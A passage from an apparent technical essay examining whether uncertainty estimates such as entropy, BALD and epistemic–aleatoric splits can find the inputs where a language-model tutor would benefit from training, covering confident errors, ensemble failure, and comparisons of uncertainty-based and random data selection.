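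The two kinds of estimate are also hard to tell apart in practice. Kirchhof and colleagues cite experiments in which aleatoric and epistemic estimates had rank correlations between 0.8 and 0.999. Aleatoric estimates detected unfamiliar inputs about as well as epistemic ones, although this is supposed to be an epistemic task.

Young (2026), in *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind*, proves that the usual measure of epistemic uncertainty, mutual information, conflicts with the usual definition, which is uncertainty that more data can remove. The proof uses a case much like the leap-year question. Suppose a learner has seen only years that don't end in 00. "Every fourth year is a leap year" and "every fourth year except most century years" both fit everything it has seen. If the learner gives each rule 50%, it has 1 bit of uncertainty about whether 1900 was a leap year. Mutual information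 counts all of this as epistemic, because knowing the rule would remove it. But the learner could see a million more years that don't end in 00 and still have 1 bit of uncertainty, while a single example from 1900 would remove it.

Whether data can reduce uncertainty therefore depends on which data the developers can get. This makes a finder more useful, because it searches where ordinary data is scarce. If one training question in 100,000 concerned a century year, developers who collected more data at random would need on the order of 100,000 questions to determine the rule.

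Young's result about ensembles is a more serious problem for a finder. Given only ordinary years, the best possible prediction for 1900 is 50% for each answer. If training works well, every copy in the ensemble learns to predict 50%. The copies then agree, so their BALD score is zero and the question looks like a coin toss. In one of Young's experiments, the ensemble's estimate of epistemic uncertainty fell by three orders of magnitude while the true value stayed the same. Under a different kind of training, disagreement between the copies mostly reflected the random starting values of their parameters.

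A model that is too small causes another error. Jiménez, Jürgens and Waegeman (2025), in a *Position* paper on estimation methods, argue that the resulting bias makes aleatoric uncertainty look too large and epistemic uncertainty too small. In a simulation in *Subjective Risk Decomposition* (2026), networks with one or two hidden units stayed too uncertain even with 20,000 training examples. The excess looked like noise, but it disappeared in wider networks. In another of the paper's experiments, more data made an overconfident network more uncertain while bringing its predictions closer to the truth, so a finder that measured learning by the fall in uncertainty would have recorded the network as getting worse.

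*Subjective Risk Decomposition* summarises the reply from defenders of the split, who say it is sound if it specifies what may change, such as the data, the inputs or the size of the model. The definition of a problem spot already does this by fixing the training procedure and the budget. A finder can therefore use the concepts, but this doesn't make the estimates more accurate.

### Confident errors

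The most serious objection to using uncertainty is that the worst problem spots may be confident mistakes. The tutor answers 29 to the leap-year question every time. Suppose the developers train four more copies on the same data, which contains thousands of ordinary leap years and almost no century years. All five copies will probably learn that every fourth year is a leap year and give 29 a probability of 0.999. Entropy, semantic entropy and BALD would then be close to zero, even though a short lesson would correct every copy.

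*Subjective Risk Decomposition* adds a term that captures this. Let μ_i be the probability that copy *i* gives to an answer, μ̄ the average over the copies, and π the true probability. If the developers draw imaginary outcomes from the copies' predictions and measure how badly π predicts them, the average squared error is

(μ̄ − π)² + average of (μ_i − μ̄)² + average of μ_i(1 − μ_i)

The first term, called *grounding*, is the distance between the copies' average and the truth. The second and third are disagreement and entropy, measured here with squares instead of logarithms.

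| Question | Copies' probabilities | True probability | Grounding | Disagreement | Entropy term |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heads on the next toss? | 0.5 and 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |
| Is 1 prime? | 0.9 and 0.1 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.16 | 0.09 |
| Was it 29 days? | 0.999 and 0.999 | 0 | 0.998 | 0 | 0.001 |

On the leap-year question, the grounding term accounts for almost all of the total. Developers need the right answer to calculate that term, but uncertainty was appealing mainly because it didn't require one.

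Confident errors are common in language models. *HACK* (2025) examined cases in which a model gave a false answer although it knew the right one. Between 9% and 43% of these errors were made with high certainty, depending on the model, the prompt and the measure of certainty, and semantic entropy also failed to detect them. Training would only have to elicit what the model already knows, so many of these failures are probably easy to fix. *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?* (2026) adds that as models learn to say when they don't know, the errors that remain are mostly confident ones. Uncertainty would then become a weaker sign of what can be learned as the actor improves.

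Using models from different companies doesn't solve the problem either. When Kaddour and colleagues asked for forecasts before the work began, all three models predicted the same result on 87% of tasks, and only 13% of those shared predictions were right.

With a trusted answer key, developers can search for failures on which the actor was sure, as the players in *Beat the Machine* did. That search would also find the misprinted percentage, so somebody has to work out each answer independently before the developers train on it.

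### A cheap filter, compared with random choice

Those who favor uncertainty as a signal can accept all this and still use it as a first filter, because sampling ten answers takes far less compute than a training run. *LLM on a Budget* (2025) describes choosing the most uncertain examples as the most common strategy in active learning, because it is simple and efficient.

Suppose a finder has 10,000 candidate sets, of which 500 are problem spots. If a filter keeps the 2,000 most uncertain sets and 300 of those are problem spots, the share of problem spots rises from 5% to 15%, and each brief training run is three times as likely to find one. The developers will miss the other 200, including most of the confident errors, unless they also test a random sample of the rejected sets.

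It is doubtful whether real filters do this well. *Random Is Hard to Beat* (Oh, Lee and colleagues, 2026) compared choosing data by uncertainty with choosing it at random in preference training, where a judge picks the better of two answers and the model learns to favour answers like it. The uncertainty method first chose the prompts with the highest entropy, then the pairs of answers where the model's implied preference for one over the other was strongest. The paper tested four models with 1.7 to 7 billion parameters on harmlessness, helpfulness and following instructions.

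Uncertainty-based selection did not consistently beat random selection in how often the judge preferred the trained model's answers, and each round took about 20 times as long. It helped most where training was unstable. Some runs of the 2-billion-parameter Gemma model collapsed with random selection, and the model's scores on general tests fell by an average of 10 to 12 points under two of the judges, but those scores hardly changed with uncertainty-based selection.

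Oh and colleagues suggest that large pretrained models need so little steering that almost any sample of their own answers is enough. That explanation fits style and tone better than missing knowledge, and they tested only one selection method. Their result also doesn't cover searches for rare failures, which a random sample may miss entirely. Foster and colleagues used a related measure, the variance of the reward, to choose problems for reinforcement learning, and it did speed up training. But that measure requires an automatic check of each answer, so it can't be used without an answer key.

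### High uncertainty outside the domain

A filter of this kind can also select many inputs that the actor was never meant to handle. Some researchers define epistemic uncertainty as distance from the training data, but an input far from that data may or may not fall within the actor's intended uses.

BALD has the same weakness for a different reason. *Prediction-Oriented Bayesian Active Learning* (2023) points out that the score rewards any information about the parameters, even if it doesn't improve predictions on the inputs that matter. A question about the dose of a child's medicine would get a high score if copies of the tutor disagreed about the answer, but a score of zero if they all named the same wrong dose. Neither score shows whether the tutor should name a dose at all. A method can instead measure how much an example would reveal about predictions on a chosen set of inputs, but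 the developers have to decide what the tutor is for before they can choose that set.
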